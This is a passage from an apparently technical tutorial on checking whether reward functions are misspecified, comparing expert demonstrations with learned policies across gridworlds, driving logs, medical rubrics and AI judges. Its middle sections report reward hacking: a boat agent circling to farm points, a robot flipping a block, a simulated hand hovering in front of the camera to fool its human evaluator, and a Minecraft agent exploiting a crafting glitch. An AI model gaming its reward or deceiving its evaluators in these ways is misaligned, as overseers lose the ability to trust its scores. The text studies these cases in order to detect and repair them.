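The two paths tie at a discount of about 0.984, so even changing it from 0.95 to 0.99 reverses the result.

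It is easy to mix discounted and undiscounted returns by mistake, because software often trains on discounted rewards and reports plain sums. Jueng's paper uses both for good reasons. It gives the best run's value as 6.38 when checking the algorithm against value iteration and as 9.3 when plotting learning curves. Both numbers are correct, but comparing an expert's return calculated one way with a policy's return calculated the other would give a meaningless gap.

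The training discount is the right one for the diagnosis because the learner was maximising the return under that discount. The plain sum is still worth computing, because if it ranks the runs correctly and the discounted sum doesn't, the discount is a likely cause. In this example, raising the discount to 0.99 would put the goal ahead without changing the pit reward.

### Replaying a log or re-simulating it

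A team can score a recorded run by replaying the log, which means setting the simulator to each recorded state in turn and computing the reward there. It can also re-simulate the run by restoring only the first state, applying the recorded actions and scoring the resulting trajectory.

ManiSkill's *Replaying/Converting Trajectories* explains that the simulation isn't perfectly repeatable, so the same actions may not produce the same run, especially when objects are moving or the task needs high precision. ManiSkill's evaluation guidance warns that an error of 0.001 can change the outcome of a task as precise as pushing a block into place. Replaying the stored states avoids this problem and is better whenever the reward depends only on logged data. Re-simulating the actions is necessary if the reward uses unrecorded data, such as contact forces, or if the team wants to know whether the expert's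 actions still work in the simulator the learner trained in.

By default, ManiSkill's replay tool saves only successful runs. This suits training data but can distort an average. If most of the failed runs began from difficult starts, leaving them out raises the expert's average, while the policy is still scored on those starts. The team should either keep the failures or drop the same starts from the policy's evaluation.

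Driving logs raise another problem, because the other drivers in the log were reacting to the human. In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) built a simulator from recorded traffic in which the other cars can either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule that makes them brake to avoid collisions. A policy they trained among braking cars collided in 6.5% of runs when tested among braking cars, but in 25.2% when the other cars repeated the log. Recorded traffic gives the human an advantage because it already fits the human's movements, while braking traffic hides some of the policy's mistakes. It is therefore worth scoring the human and the policy in both kinds of traffic.

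Logs of human driving often contain positions but no pedal or steering inputs. If the reward depends only on positions and speeds, the team can score the log without them. Otherwise it has to infer the actions by asking what input would have moved the car from one recorded state to the next. Fu and colleagues tried several ways of describing an action:

- As a change in position and heading, the inferred actions reproduced the log exactly, but 4.33% of runs contained a movement that broke the simulator's limits on acceleration or steering.
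- As acceleration and steering, no run broke the limits, and the simulated car ended up 0.04 metres from the recorded one on average.
- With acceleration and steering rounded to a fixed set of values, the average error was 0.09 metres.

The share of runs with a collision stayed between 0.61% and 0.67% in all three cases, so the inferred actions were accurate enough for a reward based on collisions. A reward that penalises harsh acceleration needs more care, because acceleration is calculated from differences between three successive positions, which magnifies small errors. At ten recordings per second, independent errors of one centimetre in position become errors of about 2.4 metres per second squared in acceleration. The reward would penalise the human for this noise in the recording. The team can smooth the positions first, or leave the acceleration penalty out for both drivers and report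 it separately.

Fu and colleagues attribute even the collisions mostly to noise in the logs, including noise in the recorded vehicle outlines, and treat the human's collision rate as the lowest any policy could be expected to reach. In NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, a numerical fault corrupted the human drivers' scores. An implausible human score is therefore a reason to watch the run before concluding that the reward is misspecified.

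### Logging each reward term separately

A total score can hide why one run beat another. One of Fu and colleagues' policies drove on average 215% as far along the route as the human. It collided in 4.91% of runs and left the road in 4.31%, against 0.67% and 0.41% for the human. The policy's reward was −1 for every time step spent in a collision or off the road, with nothing for progress. If each collision or road departure is counted once per run, the policy averages about −0.092 and the human −0.011. The human's higher score suggests a problem with the learner.

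Suppose the reward also gave one point for covering the same distance as the human, and proportionally more or less for other distances. The policy would average about 2.06 and the human 0.99, so the same driving would suggest that the reward is misspecified. If the team records progress, collisions and road departures separately, it can see that the progress term determines which driver scores higher, and it can try other weights without rerunning anything.

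Separate records matter even more when the score multiplies its parts. CARLA's driving score is the fraction of the route completed times a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Suppose a car commits an infraction at the end of each tenth of the route, and each one multiplies the score by 0.7. The score for completing the route is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. The score for stopping just before the third infraction is 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147, about five times as high. Nguyen and colleagues note that agents on long routes sometimes score higher by stopping early.

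In their own test on routes averaging 12 kilometres, a new model scored 3.52 and its predecessor 1.08, although the new model completed only 39.7% of the route, compared with 50.2% for the old one. Nobody could tell from the total scores alone whether the new model drove better or just covered less distance. Its distance-adjusted infraction factor was also higher, at 0.22 against 0.04, so it did drive more safely.

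### How many runs are enough

Suppose ten expert runs average 50 points with a standard deviation of 20, and 200 policy runs average 58 with a standard deviation of 15. The expert gap is −8, which looks like a misordering. Its standard error is

√(20²/10 + 15²/200) = √(40 + 1.125) ≈ 6.4.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −21 to +5. The true gap could be positive or negative, so the team can't yet tell whether the reward scores the expert or the policy higher. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the expert runs, and adding policy runs could not bring the standard error below 6.3. With 100 expert runs, the standard error falls to √(4 + 1.125) ≈ 2.3. If the averages stay the same, the interval is then about −12.5 to −3.5, and the team can conclude that the reward scores the policy higher.

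A hundred runs by a skilled human may cost too much. The team can often manage with fewer by pairing them, which means running the policy from the same start states as the expert and averaging the differences. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, gives the variance for comparisons that share their random seeds. For M pairs of runs it is

(σ_E² + σ_L² − 2σ_EL) / M,

where σ_E and σ_L are the standard deviations of the expert's and the policy's returns and σ_EL is their covariance. If a difficult start lowers both returns, the covariance is positive and the subtraction removes that shared variation.

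Suppose the two returns in the example above have a correlation of 0.8. Their covariance is 0.8 × 20 × 15 = 240, so the variance of one difference is 400 + 225 − 480 = 145. Twelve pairs give a standard error of about 3.5. With so few pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors either side of the mean difference, from about −15.7 to −0.3. This barely excludes zero, so the team can reach a verdict. Without pairing, they would need about 30 expert runs to do so, even with 200 policy runs.

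*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) tested seed pairing in a simulated economy and found that paired comparisons are more precise than independent ones when the outcomes are positively correlated, and no better when they are uncorrelated. Because the policy is easy to run, the team can also run it many times from each start and compare the expert's score with the policy's average.

### Counting cases instead of averaging

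An average can also mix up faults in the scoring function with faults in the search. Ng's case-by-case tally separates them. In his example, the scoring function causes 95% of the errors and the search causes 5%. Even a perfect search would remove only about 5%, so the team should work on the scoring function.

The tally can disagree with the average. Suppose the policy behaves worse than the expert from each of 100 start states. It outscores the expert by 2 points in 95 of them, and the expert outscores it by 60 points in the other 5. The average gap is

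(5 × 60 − 95 × 2) / 100 = +1.1,

which points to the learner. The tally shows that the reward ranks the two runs wrongly in 95 cases out of 100. A better learner might fix the other five, but the reward would still favour the worse behaviour nearly everywhere else. A tally counts every error equally, however, so the team should also look at what happened in those five. If they were crashes, they may be the most urgent thing to fix.

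A tally is most reliable when each case has a fixed score, as in speech recognition, where the same sentence gets the same score every time. In a random environment, chance can reverse which side scores higher in some cases. In the paired example above, the differences average −8 with a standard deviation of about 12. If they follow a normal distribution, the expert will score higher in about 25% of pairs even if the true gap is −8 from every start state. A tally of 75% to 25% would then be no evidence of a second fault. Repeating the runs from each start state and tallying the averages makes these reversals rarer.

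## When the policy outscores the expert

A policy can outscore the expert without the reward being misspecified, even when both are scored on equal terms over enough runs to trust the averages. The policy may be better at the task, as the later helicopter controllers often were, and AI systems now outperform experts in many fields. As before, whether the reward is at fault depends on an independent judgement of which one behaved better.

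Strange behaviour is weak evidence of whether a policy has improved on the expert or gamed the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts and proved pivotal. A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so its move was an improvement, whereas flipping the block was reward gaming. Krakovna and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. A team can still collect evidence that makes the judgement easier.

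### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

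The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle and timed its laps to hit all three just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The agent's score was also higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the course has 32 targets worth 100 points each. A human who hits 30 scores 3,000, and a perfect race scores 3,200. In the lagoon, the agent earns 300 points per ten-second lap, so after two minutes it has done twelve laps and has 3,600 points, 20% more than the human and 400 more than a perfect race.

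The expert gap is −600, but the burning boat is clearly not the better racer, so the game score ranks the two in the wrong order. A better learning algorithm would only make the boat circle more efficiently. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that OpenAI had trained an agent to race better than people.

### Telling gaming from improvement

The boat's fault is obvious to anyone who watches it, so the team should start by watching the highest-scoring runs. If only a few runs contain an exploit, they are likely to be near the top, and a random sample could miss them. Watching some average runs also helps, because an improvement usually looks like a better version of the same behaviour, while an exploit may look like a different activity. One camera view may not be enough. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object,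 which made the human evaluator think it was grasping the object.

The next thing to find out is where the extra points came from. If the reward is a weighted sum of terms, the expert gap splits exactly into one contribution per term:

Δ = w₁(E₁ − L₁) + w₂(E₂ − L₂) + …,

where w is a term's weight and E and L are the expert's and the policy's average totals for that term. In the driving example above, adding a progress term was enough to put the policy ahead of the human. An advantage in something the designers want for its own sake is reassuring. An advantage that comes entirely from a bonus they added to speed up learning is suspicious. The boat's score had only one kind of point, so a split by term would have shown nothing. A split by location would have shown that all 3,600 points came from three targets.

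Sometimes the policy's average return is enough to prove that something is wrong. Let C be the highest return that any run can earn while doing the intended task. If the policy's average is above C, at least some of its runs are not doing that task. In the gridworld, no walk to the goal can return more than 6.38. With a pit reward of 20, the agent averages 16.86, so it must be doing something else. With the normal pit penalty, the agent's 6.38 beats the 5.56 of a demonstrator who takes ten steps, but it does not exceed C.

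The team rarely knows C exactly, but any upper bound on it will do. For the invented boat race, counting the targets gives a bound of 3,200. The bound has to come from the scoring rules, not the best human run, or every superhuman policy would look like a cheat. A policy that scores below the bound may still be cheating. In the block-stacking example, if the two blocks are the same size, the bottom face of a flipped block is exactly as high as the bottom face of a stacked one, so the robot could have earned the same score by stacking.

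If watching and counting don't settle the question, experts should compare the runs directly. Each expert sees two runs from the same starting point, in random order, without the scores and, if possible, without knowing which run is the policy's. The expert chooses the run that did the task better and explains why. The explanation matters because an expert who prefers the policy's run may have noticed only the feature that the reward measures.

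The team should also measure an outcome that matters to the task but that the reward leaves out. Finishing time would have been enough for the boat. Training raises whatever the reward measures, even if the task goes no better, but it improves an omitted outcome only if that outcome is connected to the reward. The team should choose the outcome before looking at the results, because with enough candidates it can find one that favours either the policy or the expert.

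### Repairing the reward and rerunning the check

An obvious fix for the boat, a bonus for finishing, can outweigh the exploit but doesn't remove it. In the invented example, a bonus of 1,000 raises the human's score to 4,000, above the agent's 3,600. But if the time limit goes from two minutes to three, the agent does eighteen laps and scores 5,400, again beating the human.

Krakovna and colleagues identify the underlying fault as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps meant to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*. This means that it pays only for changes in some quantity Φ that depends on the current state. With no discount, the payments over a run add up to

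(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

The intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is how far along the course the boat is, a boat that circles back to where it started earns nothing for the loop, however long the run lasts.

Before retraining, the team can test a repaired reward by scoring the old recordings again. The human's race should now score higher than the lagoon run across a range of time limits. Passing this test shows only that the new reward handles the old exploit. The team still has to retrain the agent and compare it with the expert again, because the new policy may have found a different exploit. The lagoon run is worth keeping as a test case for later versions of the reward.

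OpenAI suggested avoiding the hand-written reward instead. An agent that imitated people would finish the course, since nearly all people do, and a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. A third idea was to train on many similar games and infer what they usually reward. OpenAI warned that these methods could have their own faults. The hand in front of the camera is an example of how feedback can go wrong.

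### Physicians and medical rubrics

Medical advice is much harder to judge than a boat race. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria, which OpenAI created with 262 doctors from 60 countries. OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria an answer meets. Developers use the criteria both to test models and to decide what to fix in training. *Cura 1T*, for example, describes a medical model whose developers trained it to include points it had been leaving out.

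Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe HealthBench's scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available, with negative results raised to zero. In one of their examples, a clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's blood pressure is still dropping after treatment with clotting factor. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the answer never directs the clinician to emergency help. Their company's assistant recommended fluids but left out the call for help and the dose, so it earned (7 − 10)/25 = −0.12, which becomes 0.

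If a physician replies only "Call the rapid response team now," the reply earns 10/25 = 0.40. Whether that score is fair depends on what the reader knows. The call may be the most important thing to mention, and a clinician who has already given clotting factor may not need the rest, but the patient is deteriorating and a reminder about fluids could help.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors who answered HealthBench questions unaided scored lowest in tests from September 2024, although doctors who edited the models' answers could improve them. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

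HealthBench Professional, which followed in 2026, tests work that clinicians might give a chatbot, including consultations, documentation and research. The physicians who wrote answers for it had unlimited time and access to the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores out of 100:

| Answers from | Score | Expert gap (physicians minus model) |
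|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | −4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | −0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | 7.6 |

The choice of tasks probably favoured the physicians. About a third of them came from sessions in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as it otherwise would have.

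The smaller differences in the table don't mean much. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested their company's medical system on the same 525 tasks. In 22% of the tasks, the user asks a follow-up question. The system's score rose from 61.0 to 66.0 when it received the whole conversation instead of only the last message. A later version scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These changes are similar in size to GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the physicians. The 15.3-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians is harder to attribute to the choice of input or grader.

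### Paying for length

Physicians write much shorter answers than models. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers were 200 to 500 words. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and most of the points at stake are for including content. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that its base model lost points on HealthBench mainly by leaving out required content, and much less by triggering penalties.

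Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios in Chinese. The median length rose from about 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from about 824 to 2,519 for the other, and both scored higher as their answers grew. Each model had the same medical knowledge at every length, so a score on these rubrics partly measures how much a model writes, though the extra content may still have been useful.

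HealthBench Professional tries to correct for this. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, in which s is the score on a scale from 0 to 1 and ℓ is the number of characters in the answer:

adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (ℓ − 2,000).

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each further 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points out of 100. KMed-31B, whose answers average about 4,400 characters, drops from about 50.2 to 43.1. The newer OpenAI model GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers average about 3,100 characters, drops from about 62.3 to 59.1.

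This adjustment can reverse a close result. Suppose a model's 3,100-character answer scores 48 and a physician's 600-character answer scores 44. After adjustment, the model has 44.8 and the physician has 48.1. If the model had scored 59, it would have dropped to 55.8 and stayed ahead. OpenAI's published averages may already include the adjustment, so anyone applying it to the table above should first check whether they do.

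The length penalty is small compared with what a criterion can be worth. In the haemophilia example, mentioning fluids adds 28 points out of 100, while each 1,000 characters subtracts 2.94. A model therefore gains on average by adding 1,000 characters of advice whenever the added text has more than about a one in ten chance of meeting a criterion worth that much. The penalty is also the same for a useful warning as for padding of the same length.

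### Do the models answer better?

One reading of these results is that the models really do give better answers. The best support comes from ratings by other physicians. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice that 51 Kenyan medical graduates and five language models gave on cases written by nurses. Six experienced family physicians rated answers to 507 cases on a scale from 1 to 5, without being told who had written them. The models did better in 9 of 11 areas. Clinicians averaged 2.58 for avoiding the omission of critical information, while the models averaged between 4.16 and 4.68. Clinicians averaged 3.16 for limiting the severity of possible harm, and every model averaged above 4.25.

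The models' answers were much longer than the clinicians', with medians from 377 to 1,015 words against 100. Yet raters scored them about the same for avoiding irrelevant material, with 4.25 to 4.35 for the models and 4.28 for the clinicians. If padding had produced the models' lead, they should have scored worse on this measure.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result with a stronger baseline. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher on every criterion and found that it missed fewer warning signs. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it does not report whether the panel knew which answers came from people.

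Alternatively, the rubrics may reward things that physicians leave out for good reasons. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that their clinicians were advising nurses and could assume the nurses knew the basics, while the models were instructed to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. More than half of the clinicians had less than a year's experience. The raters may also have guessed who wrote each answer from its length and structure.

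The weights are also open to question. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for weighting one criterion above another. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, some criteria require an answer to name a supporting source, so a doctor who applied the right guideline without naming it would lose those points.

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, which is a problem for this second reading because another doctor thought the details that one doctor leaves out were important enough to score. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) also found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases where at least two of them had judged whether an answer met a criterion. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained very little of the variation in their judgements, so replacing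 a few harsh graders would not help. Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so telling the graders who will read the answer might reduce it.

The AI grader also adds some uncertainty. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that AI judges were little better than chance at telling which answers clinicians considered complete. Graders do better on specific questions than on broad ones like completeness. Zhao and colleagues' automated grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of individual criteria.

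The blind ratings make it unlikely that the rubrics alone produced the models' lead, though length probably makes it look bigger. Four kinds of evidence would help to settle how much of it is real:

- Physicians and models could each write a short and a long answer to every question. If the physicians' long answers scored as well as the models' long ones, the physicians had the knowledge and had chosen not to include it. If the models' short answers still won, length would not explain the lead.
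- Blind raters could mark each omission according to whether it would change what this particular reader did next.
- Physicians could edit a model's answer until they preferred it, and a second group could confirm the preference blind. If the better version scored lower, the rubric would have misordered that pair. The 2024 tests are mildly reassuring here, because the physicians' edits raised the scores.
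- Researchers could follow what happens to patients.

The last of these can give a different answer from expert ratings. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without AI help. Treatment plans from the clinicians with AI help had 71% higher odds of a better rating from experts. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group's patients and 2.0% of the other group's. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI group but was also compatible with no effect. Failures were rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested the AI only as an adviser to clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and made the decisions themselves.

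Answers that physicians write unaided are now doubtful as expert demonstrations for checking a medical reward, because they are no longer clearly better than the model's. Edited answers that a second group prefers are safer.

### AI judges and expert writing

A similar result appears in scientific writing, and length cannot explain it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took high-quality papers, removed one section from each, and had language models write a replacement of similar length. An AI judge chose the model's version over the original between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judge used a rubric that another model had generated for the paper, the model-written section scored higher every time.

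The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results of each paper. A section that repeated all of them scored well, even if it read like a summary of the whole paper, and human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. But Li and colleagues assumed the published sections were better and did not ask readers to compare them with the models' versions.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025) tested AI judges on pairs of texts for which people's preferences were already known. The judges did particularly badly when one text was by a person and the other by an AI, and they tended to prefer the AI's. The best system without special training for the task was a program that only detects AI writing. It was nearly perfect on the human–AI pairs from *Art or Artifice*, where literary experts had judged stories by professional writers and by AI, because the experts almost always preferred the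 human text. The AI judges had trouble choosing the human text in these pairs.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and finds that literary experts favoured professional writers, while ordinary readers often preferred AI texts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human evaluators saw little difference in quality between human and AI stories, but the AI judge rated the two groups differently on all 11 dimensions and gave every AI story a perfect score on several, including originality. A team can therefore find bias in a judge even when the human text is no better, by checking whether the judge's ratings of the two groups differ much more than people's do.

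Li and colleagues repaired their rubrics and repeated the comparison. They showed a language model the cases where the human section had lost and asked it to rewrite the instructions for generating rubrics. The new rubrics gave more credit for selecting what belonged in a section. On papers not used in this process, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

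That result shows that the new rubrics work on unfamiliar papers, but it isn't evidence that the human text is better, because the repair was designed to make the human text win. For more independent evidence, Li and colleagues trained a model on the repaired rubrics and did a blind comparison of its writing and the untrained version's, using their own papers. They preferred the trained model's section 16 times out of 18.

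They also built new rubrics after each round of training to look for the model's remaining faults. On a scale where the human text scores 10, training raised the model's score from 8.1 to 11.3 on the first set of rubrics, which it had trained on, and from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set, which it had not trained on.

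## When the expert outscores the policy

When the expert gap is positive, the team still has to find out why the policy fell short. The size of the gap is a first clue, but it is hard to interpret until the team also scores an untrained policy that acts at random. Suppose random play earns 0 and the expert earns 1,000. A policy that earns 20 has learned almost nothing, which suggests a bug or a reward that the policy rarely encounters. A policy that earns 900 has learned most of the task, and longer training or a larger network may be enough to close the gap.

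| Cause | Typical sign | Simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor exploration | The policy never reaches the states where the expert earns its reward | Start runs in those states |
| Unstable optimisation | The return rises and then falls, or varies widely between random seeds | Score earlier saved versions of the policy |
| Too small a model | The policy can't copy the expert even on the recorded runs | Try a larger network |
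| Missing observations | The expert acts differently in situations that look the same to the policy | Show the policy what the expert sees |
| Too little training | The return is still rising when training stops | Train for longer |
| Bug | The learner fails on a task with a known answer | Solve a small version exactly |

The signs can mislead, as in a game of NetHack described in *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026). NetHack is a dungeon game displayed as text, and in this game an open door looked like a piece of wall. GPT-5.6 Sol used a route planner it had written, which never treated the door as passable. The agent declared the level sealed and finished with 119 points. In the same game, Claude Opus 5.5 got past the door and scored 15,718. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score came from a program that misread the screen, though it looks like the result of poor exploration.

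### Cheap tests first

The team can check the learning curve without any new training. If it is still rising, they may have stopped too soon. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports NetHack agents that kept improving over 30 billion training samples, so a gap between expert and policy measured after one billion would be partly due to the short run.

Scoring earlier versions of the policy shows whether it found better behaviour and then lost it. Singh and colleagues let language models improve at several games by revising their own notes and programs between rounds. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until the last round, when an error in one of its tools sharply lowered its score. In such a case, going back to an earlier version recovers most of the loss.

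Next, the team can run the learner on a version of the task small enough to solve exactly. Jueng did this on the five-by-five gridworld with its normal rewards, comparing Q-learning's preferred moves with the best moves from value iteration. After 50,000 runs, the two sets of moves matched in 98.5% of cells on average, and the few errors were in cells the agent rarely visited. A learner that does much worse on such an easy task probably has a bug or a bad setting.

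A badly chosen discount can make a fault in the specification look like a fault in the learner. Jueng's agent never solved the grid with a discount of zero. The discount was at fault, because it counts only the first step, where the reward is −0.1 whichever way the agent moves. The expert and the policy therefore tie under the reward and discount used in training. If their returns are compared without discounting, the best path gets 9.3 and the agent gets −6.1, and this gap of 15.4 seems to point to the learner.

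A small version can also show how the difficulty grows with the length of the task. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, use a cliff walk in which each of N steps has one correct move and one that sends the agent back to the start, with a reward only at the end. An agent that picks moves at random needs about 2ᴺ attempts to reach the reward, or roughly a million for 20 steps. If a learner manages 5 steps easily, struggles with 10 and never finishes 20, poor exploration is the likely cause, as it was for the gridworld agent that stopped at the nearer pit.

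### Starting late in the demonstration

Salimans and Chen's remedy for the cliff walk also works as a test. They start the agent one step from the end of the demonstration, where a single correct move earns the reward. Once it has learned that move, they start it one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning. The agent needs about N steps to learn each of the N moves, so the total grows with N² instead of 2ᴺ. A 20-step walk then takes hundreds of steps instead of a million attempts.

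Salimans and Chen trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb down a ladder, cross a rope and jump over a skull to reach the first key. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one 15-minute demonstration, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes, and it scored 71,500. They then started the agent near the end of the recording and compared its score with the demonstrator's from that point on. Whenever at least 20% of the runs matched or beat the demonstrator, they moved the starting point earlier in the recording. The trained agent scored 74,500 from the beginning of the game, while the best earlier result they list was 41,098.

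For a diagnosis, the team should note where progress stops:

- If the agent fails even one step from the reward, exploration is not the problem. The team should look for a bug, a missing observation or a network that is too small.
- If it succeeds from late starts but gets stuck at a particular point, the team should watch what happens there.
- If it works its way back to the beginning, poor exploration explains most of the original gap.

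Salimans and Chen ran into several of these causes in one project. They needed a much larger network than was usual for Atari and had to carefully tune how random the agent's actions were. The method did not work well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. They suspected the cause was the agent's low-resolution view of the screen, because they found those games hard to play from the same images themselves, and larger networks helped somewhat.

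The full procedure took 128 graphics processors two weeks, although the first few starting points need far less computation and may be enough to reveal a bug. It also requires a simulator that can restore any recorded state, so it can't be run on a real helicopter. The trained agent can also do much worse when the game changes slightly. When the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000, so the agent had partly learned one particular route through a predictable game.

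### Imitating the expert, then resuming reinforcement learning

The most informative test has two stages. The team first trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state (*behaviour cloning*). If the policy can't reproduce the expert's actions even on the recordings, the network may be too small or the observations may leave out something the expert used. If it can reproduce them but does badly in new runs, there may be too few demonstrations. Once the cloned policy performs the task reasonably well, the team continues training it with reinforcement learning under the original reward and watches what changes.

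If the policy keeps or improves on the expert's behaviour, exploration was the problem. The learner can represent and maintain good behaviour but could not find it from scratch.

If the return rises while the behaviour gets worse, the reward is gameable. The original policy did earn less than it could have, but the team has to withdraw its conclusion that repairing the learner would fix the behaviour. In the gridworld with a pit reward of 20, for instance, a policy cloned from the expert would at first walk to the goal, but further training could lead it to the higher-scoring pit.

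If both the return and the behaviour get worse, the learner is unstable. It started with good behaviour and lost it, even though keeping it would have produced a higher return.

The test can miss an exploit. Teams often penalise the policy for moving away from the one cloned from the expert, and a strong penalty will preserve the expert's behaviour whatever the reward favours. The team should relax the penalty and train long enough for the policy to change.

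*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to imitate people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to reward for obtaining items on the way to a diamond. The agent found that if it clicked on a recipe and closed the inventory at the right moment, an item would appear without being made. The reward counted this phantom item, but the agent couldn't use it. Without a working crafting table, it could not make a pickaxe or anything that required one.

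This was reward gaming, yet it earned less than playing properly because the agent missed all the later rewards. The agent did not game the reward when the researchers started from a model trained specifically on the first few minutes of human games, when players make tables and simple tools. The reward had a bug and the agent had learned a poor strategy, but comparing total scores alone would have revealed only the poor strategy.

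A more encouraging result comes from Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*. They recorded 1,024 NetHack games played by a larger language model, trained two smaller models to imitate them, and then continued with reinforcement learning on the game score. The players chose from a library of hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. The average scores were:

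| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 542 | 626 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 550 | 675 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 831 | 1,016 |

Both models' final scores were about 51% higher than with the same amount of reinforcement learning alone. A separate measure of progress, based on how deep the character got and how experienced it became, also rose, by 29% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. That makes it less likely that the models were merely gaming the score. The comparison leaves out the work of recording the games and training on them, so it does not show that imitation was the most efficient way to get the improvement.

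### A correct ranking with nothing to follow

A reward can rank the expert first and still be nearly useless for training. Suppose a language model must solve a hard programming problem, and the reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The reference solution scores 1. The model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, so its average reward is 0.001 and the expert gap is 0.999.

A common way to train on such rewards is *group-relative* training. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Some versions, including the one in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt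 in 16 succeeds, its advantage before any division is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375, and each failure has an advantage of −0.0625. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*I-SDPO* (2026) gives the probability that a whole group fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴷ. For the programming problem,

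(1 − 0.001)¹⁶ = 0.984,

so about 98.4% of groups contain no success and give no signal. On average, the model makes about 1,000 attempts for every group it can learn from. Larger groups barely change this. With 64 attempts, 93.8% of groups fail completely, but each group costs four times as much, so a useful one still takes about 1,000 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1, only 18.5% of groups of 16 fail completely. Training can therefore go well once the model succeeds fairly often, but may never get that far.

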